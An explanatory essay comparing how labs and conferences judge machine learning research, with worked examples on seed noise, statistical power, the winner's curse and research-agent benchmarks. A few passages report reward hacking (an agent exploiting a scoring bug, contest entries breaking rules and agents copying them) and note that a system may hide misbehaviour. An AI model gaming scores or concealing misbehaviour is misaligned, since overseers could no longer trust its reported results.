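# Model improvement and publishable novelty as tests of successful AI research

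## What counts as success in a lab and at a conference

Companies and universities tend to judge machine learning research differently. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. They mostly count research as successful if a change makes a model measurably better, or equally good with less computation, and the company keeps the change for its next model. This is the model improvement criterion. Academics mostly count research as successful if qualified reviewers judge it new, sound and significant enough to publish, which is the publishable novelty criterion.

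The difference matters because labs are trying to hand research over to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Testing whether such a system works requires a check, meaning a procedure that decides whether a research result meets a criterion. Measuring a model is a different kind of check from asking three experts for their opinion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics and frontier lab researchers also expect different things from automation, with the academics more sceptical of explosive growth.

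### A small change to a training recipe

One invented idea, followed through both workplaces, makes the criteria easier to compare. It concerns the training of a language model, a program that predicts text. The model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program measures how badly it did. That measure is the loss:

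loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct token)

The sum runs over n tokens. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of one tenth adds 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. After each batch of text, the program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The learning rate sets the size of those moves, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes over the run. Most schedules lower the learning rate at the end so that training finishes with small corrections.

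For a real schedule, take OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage, during which the learning rate fell in a straight line to zero over 23,852 updates. Suppose a researcher suspects that the straight line slows learning down too early, and proposes a curve. With η₀ for the starting rate and s for the fraction of the stage completed, the two schedules are:

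- straight line: η = η₀ × (1 − s)
- curve: η = η₀ × (1 − s²)

Halfway through the stage, the straight line has fallen to 50% of the starting rate and the curve only to 75%, and both end at zero. The results given below for the curve are also invented.

### The route through the lab

OpenAI describes much of AI research, though not all of it, as a labour-intensive process whose goal is "integrating a new improvement to model intelligence or performance" into one of its core models. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process. This is the company's account of itself. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work more finely,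 sorting more than sixty tasks into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). It is modelled on O\*NET, the database economists use to break American jobs into tasks.

The researcher first tests the curve with an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. This means training one small model with the straight line and another with the curve. The straight-line version is the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains openly available models, builds its training guide, *The Smol Training Playbook*, around this routine. In the guide, choosing a baseline comes first and "the discipline of derisking" each modification comes next. The small model's loss serves as a proxy metric, a measurement that takes less compute and stands in for the quality of the large model.

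The comparison has to be at equal compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training consumes, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, uses a common estimate for it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. A server with eight high-end chips can sustain roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is enough to finish in just under an hour. Training on more tokens usually lowers the loss whatever the schedule, so if a schedule wins only with extra tokens, its gain comes from the extra training. Here both versions train on the same number of tokens and use the same amount of compute.

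Equal compute is not enough to make the test fair. The curve's learning rate averages two thirds of η₀ over the stage, which is one third higher than the straight line's average of half of η₀. If η₀ was too low, the curve would win for that reason alone, and raising η₀ under the old schedule might do just as well. A careful researcher searches for the best starting rate under each schedule before comparing them.

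Seed noise is the variation that comes only from random initialisation and data order, so two runs of an identical recipe give slightly different losses. AI2 released OLMo 2 1B mid-training runs with three random seeds, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses a second one as a reference because it covers the same data in a different order. Suppose the researcher runs each schedule three times and gets losses of 2.409, 2.412 and 2.415 for the straight line and 2.403, 2.406 and 2.409 for the curve. The averages differ by 0.006. With a single run of each, the researcher could have seen a tie (2.409 against 2.409) or a gain of 0.012, twice the average difference, by chance. Guarding against this error takes little compute, since all six runs finish in under six hours on one server.

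The researcher should compute these losses on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, since a model can do well on familiar text by remembering it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, require the same precaution. A team that chooses among hundreds of changes by the same few benchmarks will gradually fit its recipe to them, even if no question enters the training data. AI2's later model report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a safeguard against this. The developers used one group of tasks for decisions on small models, for example those under a billion parameters, and another for decisions about the final run. They kept four benchmarks out of development altogether, each covering a broad ability that they were trying to improve.

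If the curve still looks good, the team repeats the test on a larger model to see whether the gain persists at scale. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, a run takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, some 540 times as many as the small one, so teams don't run it three times without a reason. Hugging Face reports that promising small ablations sometimes do not carry over, and that it restarted one of its own training runs after a trillion tokens. Small tests can also reject ideas that would work at scale. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, one of whom described training methods that had never worked on small models and now work on large ones. A lab that screens every idea with a small ablation will discard such methods without learning that they work on larger models.

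A lower average loss can also hide declines in particular abilities. The larger model may predict ordinary prose better but write worse code or lose some of its Portuguese. The team therefore runs a regression check, a broad set of evaluations on abilities that the change was not meant to affect. The results often conflict. Hugging Face, for example, lists multilinguality among several competing objectives that it had to balance. Someone has to decide how much a little Portuguese matters relative to arithmetic, because the evaluations don't determine that.

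The last decision is whether to include the curve in the main training run, where it has to work alongside every other planned change and a mistake wastes far more than an afternoon on a test server. OpenAI says that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale them up. Epoch AI likewise gives the decision to scale up a particular recipe as an example of a task that takes some "taste". Research taste here means skill at choosing, before the results are known, which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The model improvement criterion therefore still relies on human judgement, but the team has measurements to inform the decision and can later check whether the finished model is better or worse than expected. With many changes going in at once, though, the team may struggle to say how much the curve contributed.

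In a lab, colleagues and whoever allocates the compute judge the work, and they can inspect and repeat the runs. They get a first result the same day, but the final one comes only with the next main run, which may be months away. If the lab keeps the curve, the researcher behind it usually gains standing inside the company and a better claim on compute for the next idea, though the public may never hear of it.

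Novelty is irrelevant to whether a model has improved. The loss would fall by the same amount if a colleague had found the curve in a ten-year-old paper. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of an open-ended task in which an AI agent has to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80% by any means it can find.

### The route through a conference

A university researcher with the same idea would probably aim to publish at a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, two of the largest in machine learning, where papers are selected by peer review. The researcher would first need to search the literature, because many people have worked on learning-rate schedules. If one of them has already published this curve, the new paper has to make a narrower claim, perhaps an explanation of why the curve works.

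How thorough the search must be depends on the venue. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous with submissions due in May, and does not reject a submission because of them. It counts preprints, which authors post without review, the same way as published papers. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR set the window at two months and told reviewers that authors need not compare their work with papers available only as preprints. A year-old preprint containing the same curve could therefore undermine a NeurIPS submission, but ICLR might excuse the authors for missing it.

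Next the researcher states what the paper contributes. NeurIPS offers five types of contribution: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. A paper presenting the curve as a better schedule would be a general paper, and a proof that the curve is optimal under certain assumptions would be theory. If the experiments had shown that the shape of the decline makes no difference, a lab would drop the idea, but the researcher could still write a negative-results paper for the conference. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require such a result to be surprising, and the paper must analyse why it happened, not just report a failed experiment.

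On soundness, a good conference reviewer and a good lab colleague ask for nearly the same things. ICLR's example of a good review, reprinted from an earlier conference, leaned towards rejection, and its complaints would also fit a careless paper about the curve. The reviewer objected that there were too few runs, that most of the results were not statistically significant, and that every method had the same step size, which made the comparison invalid because the paper's own method might simply suit that value. These are again the problems of seed noise and tuning η₀.

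The paper, at most nine pages and without the authors' names, then goes to reviewers, usually three or four, who do not know who wrote it. At NeurIPS they rate it from 1 to 4 on each of four qualities and from 1 to 6 overall. Clarity is one of the four. The other three correspond closely to the words "sound", "significant" and "new" in the publishable novelty criterion:

- **Quality.** Reviewers ask first, "Is the submission technically sound?", and then whether theory or experiments support the claims.
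- **Significance.** They consider whether other researchers or practitioners are "likely to use the ideas or build on them", and whether the paper advances understanding.
- **Originality.** They look for new insights and a clear difference from earlier work, but "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method".

That last clause leaves room for a paper that explains the behaviour of existing schedules. ICLR likewise tells reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject. The handbook's examples of a paper that deserves a 1 on the NeurIPS scale, a strong reject, include one "with well-known results", whereas in a lab, a well-known method that nobody had tried yet could be the best result of the month.

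Reviewers work mainly from the paper. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers have no obligation to read the supplementary material, let alone retrain a model. They also have to judge significance in advance by guessing whether other people will want the curve, whereas a lab that adopts it finds out whether it was useful to that lab.

Suppose the first reviewer of the curve likes its simplicity, the second wants a comparison with an older curved schedule, and the third doubts that the gain holds on large models. The researcher answers each in a rebuttal. NeurIPS allows rebuttals of up to 10,000 characters per review, which may include new results, but unlike ICLR it does not let authors revise the paper at this stage. The comparison is easy to add. The researcher may be unable to test a large model, because a run at 7 billion parameters costs more than many university groups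 can spend. NeurIPS reminds its reviewers that authors may lack the infrastructure for large experiments at short notice.

An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, decides whether to accept each one. Before the rebuttal, the chair writes a first assessment to tell the authors what would most affect the outcome. Afterwards, the chair leads the discussion, makes a decision, and reviews it with a senior area chair to keep standards consistent. The chair rarely overrules unanimous reviewers, and doing so requires a justification as thorough as a full review.

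For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS set the paper deadline at 6 May, released the reviews on 22 July, ran the discussion from 27 July to 10 August and scheduled decisions for 24 September. The researcher waits 141 days from deadline to decision, and a rejection usually means starting again at another conference. Acceptance gives the researcher a public, dated result under their own name, of the kind that counts towards degrees, jobs and grants, even if no one uses the curve to train a model.

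### Where the criteria overlap

A lab and a conference can reach opposite verdicts on the same result. A lab might keep a training schedule that reviewers would call a minor variation on known work, and reviewers might admire an analysis of schedules whose practical gain disappears on large models. However, much research passes both tests, and neither workplace applies only one of them. Academics regularly report benchmark gains, often as their main evidence. Labs publish papers and hire people who can write them. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) draws on public job descriptions and hiring processes at leading labs and technology companies, and counts "publication-minded inquiry" among the core skills now spread across research and engineering jobs.

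Some good research doesn't improve any model. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, can succeed by explaining a known behaviour. Labs do this kind of work too, along with safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI research and development, and says that safety progress is harder to measure than capability progress, partly because a system may hide its misbehaviour. A safety team that discovers hidden misbehaviour has helped its lab even before anyone changes the model.

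Academic venues reward more than novelty. The journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) has a certification for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce other people's published work. TMLR's instructions to reviewers require these papers to go beyond verification and add something substantial, such as further baselines, ablations or insights. A university group that reran the curve on new data, against baselines that the original paper left out, could qualify.

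## What makes a research result cheap to check

An automated researcher could produce results faster than people can assess them, so its value depends on how quickly someone can tell the good results from the bad. Some tasks take much less work to verify than to solve, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. For other tasks the asymmetry is reversed. Someone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years.

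Wei derives from this what he calls verifier's law: the more easily people can verify solutions to a task, the more easily they can train AI to solve it. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program scores each attempt and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Wei therefore looks for tasks where people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a similar list in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted. In Karpathy's version, a system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each.

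As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore support the claim that AI systems come to solve verifiable tasks, but they include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

### Six properties of a check

Applied to research, the argument favours model improvement over publishable novelty as a test of success. The table compares the two criteria on six properties for a lab testing an idea on a small model.

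| Property | Model improvement | Publishable novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a number? | Yes, a loss or a benchmark score | Only ratings, which record opinions |
| Cost per check | Minutes or hours on one server | Hours of work for each of several experts |
| Delay | The same day | Months |
| Noise | Differs by seed, and more runs average it out | Differs by reviewer, and extra reviewers are scarce |
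| Openness to gaming | Faulty or exploitable scoring code | Overclaiming, or an old idea under a new name |
| Reuse | The same test works for the next idea | The literature changes, and a result is new only once |

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and interpret experiments with little human help. It includes measures intended to capture both model improvement and novelty. It measures a change's utility by subtracting the model's performance before the change from its performance after. This shows a lab whether the change improved the model, at least on the chosen metric. The academic contribution rate is the share of an agent's changes that are algorithmic, such as new losses or architectures, rather than engineering work such as tuning. This rate only classifies changes by type, so a useless new loss function could raise it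 as much as an important one.

Checks differ greatly in cost and delay. Modded-nanoGPT is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds better than the previous one. The contestants had first run dozens of failed experiments, which is practical when a server can fit more than forty runs into an hour. The same server could complete about 150,000 runs in the 141 days between the NeurIPS deadline and its decisions.

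A numerical score can still be wrong if there is a bug in how it is computed. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes an agent whose task was to predict which of two models would win a comparison, or whether they would tie. The agent's code stored the outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Because of this mismatch, the function returned a loss of exactly zero whatever the predictions were. A correctly computed loss of zero would require a model to give every correct answer a probability of one, so the search selected this unremarkable model as its best candidate. The paper's remedy is to compute the score with code that the agent does not control. This also helps prevent reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting the scoring procedure.

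Even a contest that OpenAI designed to be "easy to verify" needed some human review. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that participants had ten minutes on eight chips to train a model that fitted into 16 megabytes, and the lowest loss on held-out text won. More than 2,000 entries arrived in eight weeks, many of them written with coding agents. Some broke the rules and scored unusually well, and other participants' agents then copied them. Scores were computed automatically, but people sometimes had to judge whether an entry's score was legitimate. The staff could not inspect every entry by hand, so they built a bot to flag entries for human review.

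A test of model improvement is easier to reuse than a test of novelty, and faster computers will not change that. Wei notes that some work done in advance can make later checks easy, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. A lab that builds a good test of training recipes can likewise apply it to every recipe it considers. Novelty, however, depends on what other people have already published. If an agent discovers the curved learning-rate schedule on Monday and its developer publishes it, an agent that rediscovers it on Tuesday has found nothing new. Training an agent to produce novelty would require resetting the literature before each attempt. A developer could hide everything published after some past date, but a model that had read the later papers during training might remember them.

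### How many runs a small gain needs

Seed noise means that even the easy check takes more work than it seems to. In the invented example of the curved schedule, three runs of each version showed an average gain of 0.006. Suppose this was partly luck and the true gain is 0.003. Suppose also that the standard deviation between seeds, σ, is 0.004, so a run's loss typically lands about that far from the long-run average.

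If the researcher averages n runs of each schedule, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of its own, called the standard error, equal to σ√(2/n). By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because a worthless change would produce one that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Researchers usually also want 80% power, an 80% chance of passing this threshold when the gain is real. For that, the true gain Δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

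n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.004² / 0.003² ≈ 28

The researcher needs 28 runs of each schedule, or 56 in total. At just under an hour per run, the 56 runs would occupy one server for a little over two days. With only three runs of each schedule, the chance of detecting the gain would be about 15%.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to benchmark scores with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per version, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in that field, typically from one to three runs, would not meet this requirement. Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. In one comparison, a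 version of the model compressed to a four-bit format varied only a third as much between seeds, which cut the requirement from 56 runs to about 7.

Real seed noise can be larger than the invented 0.004. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters, estimated from five runs. With that much noise, detecting a gain of 0.003 would take about 117 runs per version. But those models trained on only 200 million tokens, and longer runs may vary less.

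Larger gains need far fewer runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a new model design and compares it with three alternatives, using three seeds for each in one small setting. The new design beat every alternative by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 200 tests. Repeating the comparison at every model size would have been "computationally prohibitive", so the results at other sizes lack this check against chance.

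Benchmark scores are also noisy because language models choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports testing nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. Reducing this noise takes less compute than reducing seed noise, since the researcher can repeat the test and average the scores without training the model again. Averaging would also reduce the noise in reviewers' ratings, but no conference can ask 28 experts to read every paper.

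### The best of 200 worthless changes

Automation increases the number of ideas tested, and with it the chance that one of them gets lucky. Suppose a research agent tries 200 changes to a training recipe, none of which has any effect, and trains one small model with each. It compares them with a baseline that it has run so often that the average is known precisely. The 200 losses scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.004. The most extreme of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean. The best change therefore appears to lower the loss by:

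2.75 × 0.004 = 0.011

This is nearly four times the real gain of the curved schedule, and it comes from chance alone. About five of the 200 changes would also pass the 5% test as improvements if the researcher tested each one separately.

When a system keeps whichever version scores best, the winning score tends to overstate how good that version is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in a system where language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a version if it scores better. When the system used the same 16 questions for every choice, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the separate questions, at most 39% of the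 rewrites after the first round were improvements, and in one setting only 4% were.

The fix is to rerun the winner with seeds that weren't used to choose it. A worthless change that won because of a lucky seed will show no gain on average in the new runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that does this with its top few candidates. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that requires fewer runs, in which teams of agents accept any gain above two standard deviations immediately and ask for a second seed only when the gain is smaller. That rule would accept four or five of the 200 worthless changes without any repetition, because a threshold designed for one comparison is too low for 200.

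Proper repetition takes more compute. Suppose the agent reruns the ten best changes. Because the baseline is already known precisely, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and detecting a gain of 0.003 takes 14 new runs per change. But each of the ten changes could produce a false success, so keeping the overall chance of any false success to 5% requires a stricter threshold and about 24 runs per change. The total is 240 runs, more than the original search needed.

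Repetition also can't recover an idea that the first round discarded. If one of the 200 changes had truly lowered the loss by 0.003, it would have had less than a one-in-five chance of finishing in the top ten after a single run. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that several stricter rules for accepting changes did not produce better systems than keeping whatever scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Held-out tests are therefore more reliable for measuring progress than for speeding it up.

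### What a small model cannot settle

The main objection to the argument is that all these calculations concern small models, while the model improvement criterion concerns the next large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) treats this as a problem of causal inference. Measuring a change's effect at full size takes at least two full-size runs, one with the change and one without, but the largest models "can only be trained once". Developers therefore measure the effect on a small model and assume that it will be the same on the large one or change predictably with size.

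Running a small experiment with more seeds makes the measurement more precise, but it does not show that the result will hold at larger scale. König and colleagues stress that only further experiments at larger scale can test this. They cite successful extrapolations, including an accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, and failures when the training data changed. Some abilities appear only above a certain model size, so experiments on smaller models cannot show how a change affects them.

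A small test can also mislead because of how the researcher sets it up. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The stricter version gave worse results at one learning rate but better results at a slightly higher one. Testing both at the same rate can therefore favor the wrong dataset, because the team training the large model will tune the rate to whichever dataset it receives. Wang and colleagues suggest using a very low learning rate in the small tests. Across 23 datasets, this brought the rankings close to those from fully tuned models, the largest of which had only a billion parameters.

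Checking the curve at full size would mean training the same large model again without the change being tested. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released, excluding the experimental runs that prepared for them. A control run would cost about as much as the final run, and a lab that adopted thirty changes would need thirty control runs to isolate each one's contribution. Each comparison would still rest on a single seed per version.

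In practice a lab checks the changes together. Suppose that thirty changes reduce loss by a combined 0.09 in small tests, but the finished model's loss is only 0.06 lower than the old recipe's trend predicted. The lab learns that its small tests overestimated the gains and can correct for this next time, but it can't tell which changes fell short, or whether the shortfall came from the winner's curse or from gains that shrank with size. The final check does test the combined gain, but it is infrequent and provides little of the rapid feedback on individual ideas that verifier's law requires.

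The objection is weaker against changes that only save compute. If an engineer writes a faster program for the same arithmetic, the lab can run a few full-size training steps with the old and new programs and compare their outputs and running times, without extrapolating from a small model. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also treats efficiency as a verifiable task on which progress has been rapid, and expects more progress soon. Its contributors doubt that success on verifiable tasks will be enough for broad recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. They argue that success in much open-ended research is not immediately clear or verifiable. The curved schedule lies between these cases because it produces a number, but the lab has to finish a long training stage to get the one it cares about.

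### Prior art, correctness and significance

Software can also check part of the novelty criterion. The software researcher Martin Monperrus observes that AI can now generate a paper in minutes while each submission takes hours of a reviewer's time, and he calls for "automated verification for automated papers". To decide whether a paper is publishable, a reviewer searches for prior art (earlier work that already contains the idea), checks that the work is correct, and estimates its significance. The amount that software could take over depends on which of these judgements the reviewer is making.

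Software is well suited to searching for prior art. A language model connected to a database of papers can search far more of them than any reviewer could read, and it can detect the same idea under another name. If it finds the curved schedule in an old paper, a person can confirm the match in a few minutes. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the schedule is new, because the idea might appear in an unindexed thesis, in another field's notation or in a company's private code. Someone also has to decide how similar earlier work must be to rule out novelty. An earlier paper might have proposed the family of schedules 1 − sᵖ without ever trying p = 2, the value that gives the curve. The curve would then be new only if p = 2 behaves in a way that the earlier paper gave no reason to expect.

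A program can check some aspects of correctness by rerunning the code, recomputing the averages from the logs and looking for test questions in the training data. Deciding whether the experiment supports the paper's claim is harder. If a researcher compared two learning rate schedules but tuned the starting learning rate for only one of them, rerunning the comparison would still reproduce the result. A reviewer, human or automated, would have to notice that the other schedule was never tuned.

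Mathematics has the most complete automatic check of correctness. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, readers do not need to follow the argument themselves, but they should check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For example, Lean can confirm that 48,611 × 90,017 = 4,375,816,387. Quite possibly nobody has published that fact, so it might also pass a search for prior art. However, Lean does not check whether a result is interesting, and this one would not interest a journal.

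Significance is the hardest of the three to automate because it depends largely on what other researchers will do with the result. Citations take years to accumulate, and they measure attention as well as usefulness. A developer could train a program to predict reviewers' ratings, but the predictions would be another proxy metric. Anyone who generated 200 papers and submitted the one with the highest predicted rating would face the winner's curse again. OpenAI had the same difficulty in its Parameter Golf contest. It could confirm the entries on its record leaderboard by reproducing them, but there was also a separate track for more experimental entries. There, the judges looked mainly for technically interesting approaches, and their three favourites were not necessarily the three with the best scores.

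## Benchmarks that score an agent by the model it improves

Researchers can build benchmarks around measured gains because these are easy to check. In these tests, a research agent receives working code, a time limit and a scoring program, and it tries to improve the score. Some designers also compare the agent's result with people's results on the same task.

### Racing against human results

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an early example, *RE-Bench*, in 2024. Wijk and colleagues wrote seven research engineering tasks, such as shortening the running time of a training script. They recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts, and scored every attempt on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts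 were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested code much faster than the experts but gained less from extra time.

Recruiting experts is expensive, and a public contest can supply human results for free. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, took theirs from modded-nanoGPT, the race to train a small model to a fixed loss. Between June 2024 and May 2025 the contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than three, in a series of 21 records. Each record comes with its code. The benchmark gives an agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next, which makes 19 tasks after the exclusion of a record that came purely from a software upgrade. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

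share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record was 600 seconds, the next was 500, and the agent gets down to 580, it has recovered 20%.

Each agent could work for up to 20 hours on a server with eight high-end chips. Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with several ways of organising the search. None of these agents recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. Zhao and colleagues then told the agents what the contestants had done, using pseudocode, a plain description, a miniature paper, or a combination of these. The best result was 46%, from o3-mini with all three formats. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one format than with no help, apparently because it tried to implement complicated changes and introduced bugs.

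In those tests every task started from clean human code. Zhao and colleagues also made o3-mini build on its own earlier work, again with every hint. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement and 20% of the second, and by the third its code showed no gain. This result would matter more than the average score to a lab that wanted a long chain of improvements, though these models are now more than a year old.

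The benchmark measures whether an agent can reproduce an improvement, and Zhao and colleagues say that it does not primarily test innovation. Some of the records may also have been in the models' training data. The contest itself is better evidence that a small, fast test can lead to something useful. It produced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates) invented by people rather than by an agent. Other researchers later showed that Muon also helps much larger models.

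### One cycle of autoresearch

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, an open-source program that lets an agent look for its own ways to improve a model. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. A person writes the third, which gives the agent its instructions in plain English.

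A cycle that happened to test the curved learning-rate schedule would run like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and the results so far, then replaces the straight line with the curve in the training file.
2. The program trains a small model from scratch for five minutes on one graphics chip.
3. The scoring code computes the loss on held-out text. Suppose the best version so far scored 1.010 and this one scores 1.007.
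4. The loss fell, so the agent saves the edit and starts the next cycle from the changed file. If the loss had risen, the agent would have gone back to the old file.
5. The agent picks another edit and repeats the process until someone stops it.

The score is in bits per byte, which is the loss per token converted to a different unit:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.8 nats per token, with tokens that average four bytes, converts to 2.8 / (0.693 × 4) = 1.01 bits per byte. The conversion matters because a model with a larger vocabulary has longer tokens and makes fewer predictions over the same text, so its loss per token can't be compared with that of a model with shorter tokens.

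The time limit also affects the score. If an edit makes each training step take 20% longer, the model completes a sixth fewer steps in five minutes, and the edit is kept only if it more than makes up for the lost training. An edit that speeds up the code can be kept even if the model learns no more per step. The agent is therefore looking for the best recipe for five minutes of training on one particular chip, which is a narrower goal than finding the best recipe at equal compute.

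These benchmarks are attractive because agents can test changes quickly. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 code changes to nanochat, Karpathy's small language model project, in 12 hours, or one every six or seven minutes, and lowered the validation loss without slowing training. But each change gets only one run, so some will be kept only because of a lucky random seed, just as the best of 200 worthless changes can look like an improvement by chance.

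In his announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy mentions the architecture, the optimizer and "all the hyperparameters" among the things an agent can adjust. Hyperparameters are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the starting learning rate. Much of what the search found was tuning of this kind. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, count two changes to the architecture beyond the routine tuning, called smear and backout. Smear mixes a little of the previous token's representation into each token. Backout subtracts some of the earlier layers' contribution before the model makes its prediction.

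Other versions of the loop have produced similar results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a team of agents that improved three starting recipes, including one from OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest. The agents combined and transferred known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the design behind most language models, though very few human papers do either. A lab's next step would be to train a larger version of the model for longer with the surviving edits, to see whether they still help.

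### Longer runs and other targets

Chen and colleagues tested whether the gains survive longer training. Their benchmark keeps Karpathy's setup but replaces the single goal of low loss with nine goals, each with its own search. In one search, the agent looks for the smallest model that scores below 1.05 bits per byte without using more memory or more computation per token than the starting program. In others, it tries to minimise training time, memory, or the delay before the finished model answers. Each search allows 100 experiments, each training a model for ten minutes on one chip. The researchers ran six agent systems with both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

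With Opus 5, the best programs cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million, the training time from 600 seconds to 210, and the peak memory from 44 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte. Each reduction came from a separate search, so no single program achieved all three. There is also no human comparison. Karpathy's original program was designed for low loss in a fixed time, and an engineer trying to shrink the model could presumably have made it much smaller too.

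A conventional automatic tuning program, which could change only a preset list of hyperparameters, got down to 26.4 million parameters and 510 seconds. Every agent system running on Opus 5 beat it on both measures, so the freedom to rewrite the code helped. Elaborate organisation helped less, since the simplest agent system in the test came second overall with both models. That system keeps one program and tries one change at a time, much like autoresearch. More complicated systems, with teams of agents or trees of hypotheses, often did worse.

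To see whether the gains lasted, Chen and colleagues trained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. All six finished behind the starting program, which they had beaten in the shorter runs. One of them had won by using few training tokens. After 30 minutes it had reached a score of 0.959 (lower is better) on 1.0 billion tokens, while the starting program needed about 1.77 billion to reach the same score. It lost its lead after about 51 minutes and ended the hour at 0.948, against 0.930 for the starting program.

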